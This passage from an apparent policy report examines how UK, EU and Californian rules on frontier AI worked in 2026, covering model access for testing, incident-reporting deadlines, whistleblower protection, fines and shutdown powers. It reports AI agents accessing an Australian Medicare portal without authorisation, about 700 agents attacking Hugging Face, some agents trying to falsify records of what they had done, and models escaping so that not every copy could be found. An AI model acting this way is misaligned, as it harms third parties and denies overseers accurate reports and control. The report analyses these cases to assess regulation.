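This arrangement failed in September 2026. The Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model.

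The US administration reversed its decision on Britain's testing of AI models in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph of 11 October. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

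In the EU, by contrast, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale since 2 August (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But the unit that would evaluate them had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A team of that size could probably examine only a few models closely.

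Hiring more people will be difficult because governments and companies want the same specialists. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose writers include Marta Ziosi, gives advice on carrying out SB 53. By publication, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

### Reporting incidents

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. Unless the portal's operators had noticed the access themselves, they had no reason for at least ten weeks to check what the agents had reached, close the gap or warn patients. A reporting duty is meant to shorten that delay, and it also lets officials warn other organisations with the same weakness.

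The main rules set very different deadlines:

| Rule | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, November 2026 proposal | 48 hours |

OpenAI took about 40 days to give notice if it discovered the Medicare access at the start of August, and about ten if it discovered it at the end of the month. A 15-day deadline might therefore have made no difference, but OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline in either case. No notice deadline would have shortened the period between June and August when OpenAI did not know about the access; a company needs better monitoring to do that.

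The Californian rule would probably not have applied to the Medicare case anyway, because SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
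- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the first and third kinds did not apply, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The fourth arguably applied, because some agents tried to falsify records of what they had done, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the state decided that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

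This is a serious weakness. Aviation authorities learn a great deal from near misses, and an attack by about 700 agents on another company is at least as serious as a near miss. Under the present definition, a company could have several escapes in a year and not have to report any to the state until one hurt somebody. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Newsom's 2024 veto of his broader bill. Newsom said then that the bill would have applied strict standards based on a model's size, without enough attention to how people used it.

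Under SB 53, California may pass any report it receives to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not mention foreign governments, so it would not ensure that Australia heard about an incident like the Medicare one. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, so other hospitals and companies depend on officials to warn them.

The EU has received more reports, but its information is still incomplete. Virkkunen told ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, yet the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. In early November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, and which had happened in Europe.

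### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees may know about a problem long before a regulator does. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These staff can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. They do not have to share a report with a director or officer who is the subject of it.

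If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If an engineer who maintains the network notices agents exchanging messages, and the company says that such risks are not part of her job, she may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of illegal activity, so it helps less if what she saw was dangerous but legal. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The November proposals would add contractors and former employees.

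The EU's whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. They protect workers generally, including contractors, whether or not they work on safety.

### Fining and stopping

A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of that turnover. Neither fine would cancel out the extra $10 billion that the company in the earlier example could earn by releasing a model early. The power to restrict sales is a greater threat, because a company would lose revenue for as long as the restriction lasted.

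The Commission has used its powers cautiously. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers. Formal cases could worsen relations with the US, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

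California acted faster, using older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance.

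Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost it far more than a penalty under SB 53. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pointing to other developers is a weak defence if OpenAI was careless, though a shared problem is a good argument for rules that apply to everyone. A court has yet to decide whether a company can create a public nuisance by testing a model badly.

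No official in California can currently order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately. The November proposals would allow such an order where there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. A company could ask a court to suspend the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

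An order to shut down a model only works if the company can find every copy, which OpenAI at first failed to do in July. The proposals would therefore require large developers to show in advance that they can shut down their models. Such an order would still do little to stop a model whose weights have been published.

The state could also limit how much AI a company uses to design its next models, and developers would have to disclose the computing power they devote to this. Such a limit would address the danger of automated research before a model was ready to sell, but it would be hard to apply because the same computers can run both an ordinary coding assistant and an AI that designs experiments.

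The recommendations set out in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) are not law, but the legislature could consider them from 7 December. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state can act before Congress does and that Congress is unlikely to override the state soon. He considers a court challenge the bigger risk. His optimism deserves some caution because he is campaigning for the plan, but the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on it.

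The White House accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Its main practical value may be that customers and investors can point to what the company promised in public.

### What the rules have changed

So far, the laws have most clearly changed what companies write down and disclose. OpenAI produced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents to the AI Office. These changes are modest. The California Legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and OpenAI's new one did not prevent the Hugging Face attack two months later.

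There is much less evidence that a law has changed how companies build or test models. The pauses of 2026 followed break-ins and escapes, and the companies did not present them as legal obligations. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI made this request after its own models had attacked Hugging Face, so the attack is a more likely cause of the change than the law.

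When the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain, Anthropic complied almost immediately and kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, although no statute appears to have required it to. This reduced outside testing. It also suggests that companies respond quickly to a government with influence over their business.

It is too early to call the laws a failure. The Commission's powers were only four months old in December, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules while companies decide how to manage the risks. It also acknowledges that California still needs stronger outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of critical incidents. The first summary would leave out the Hugging Face attack under the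 definition the state applied in 2026.
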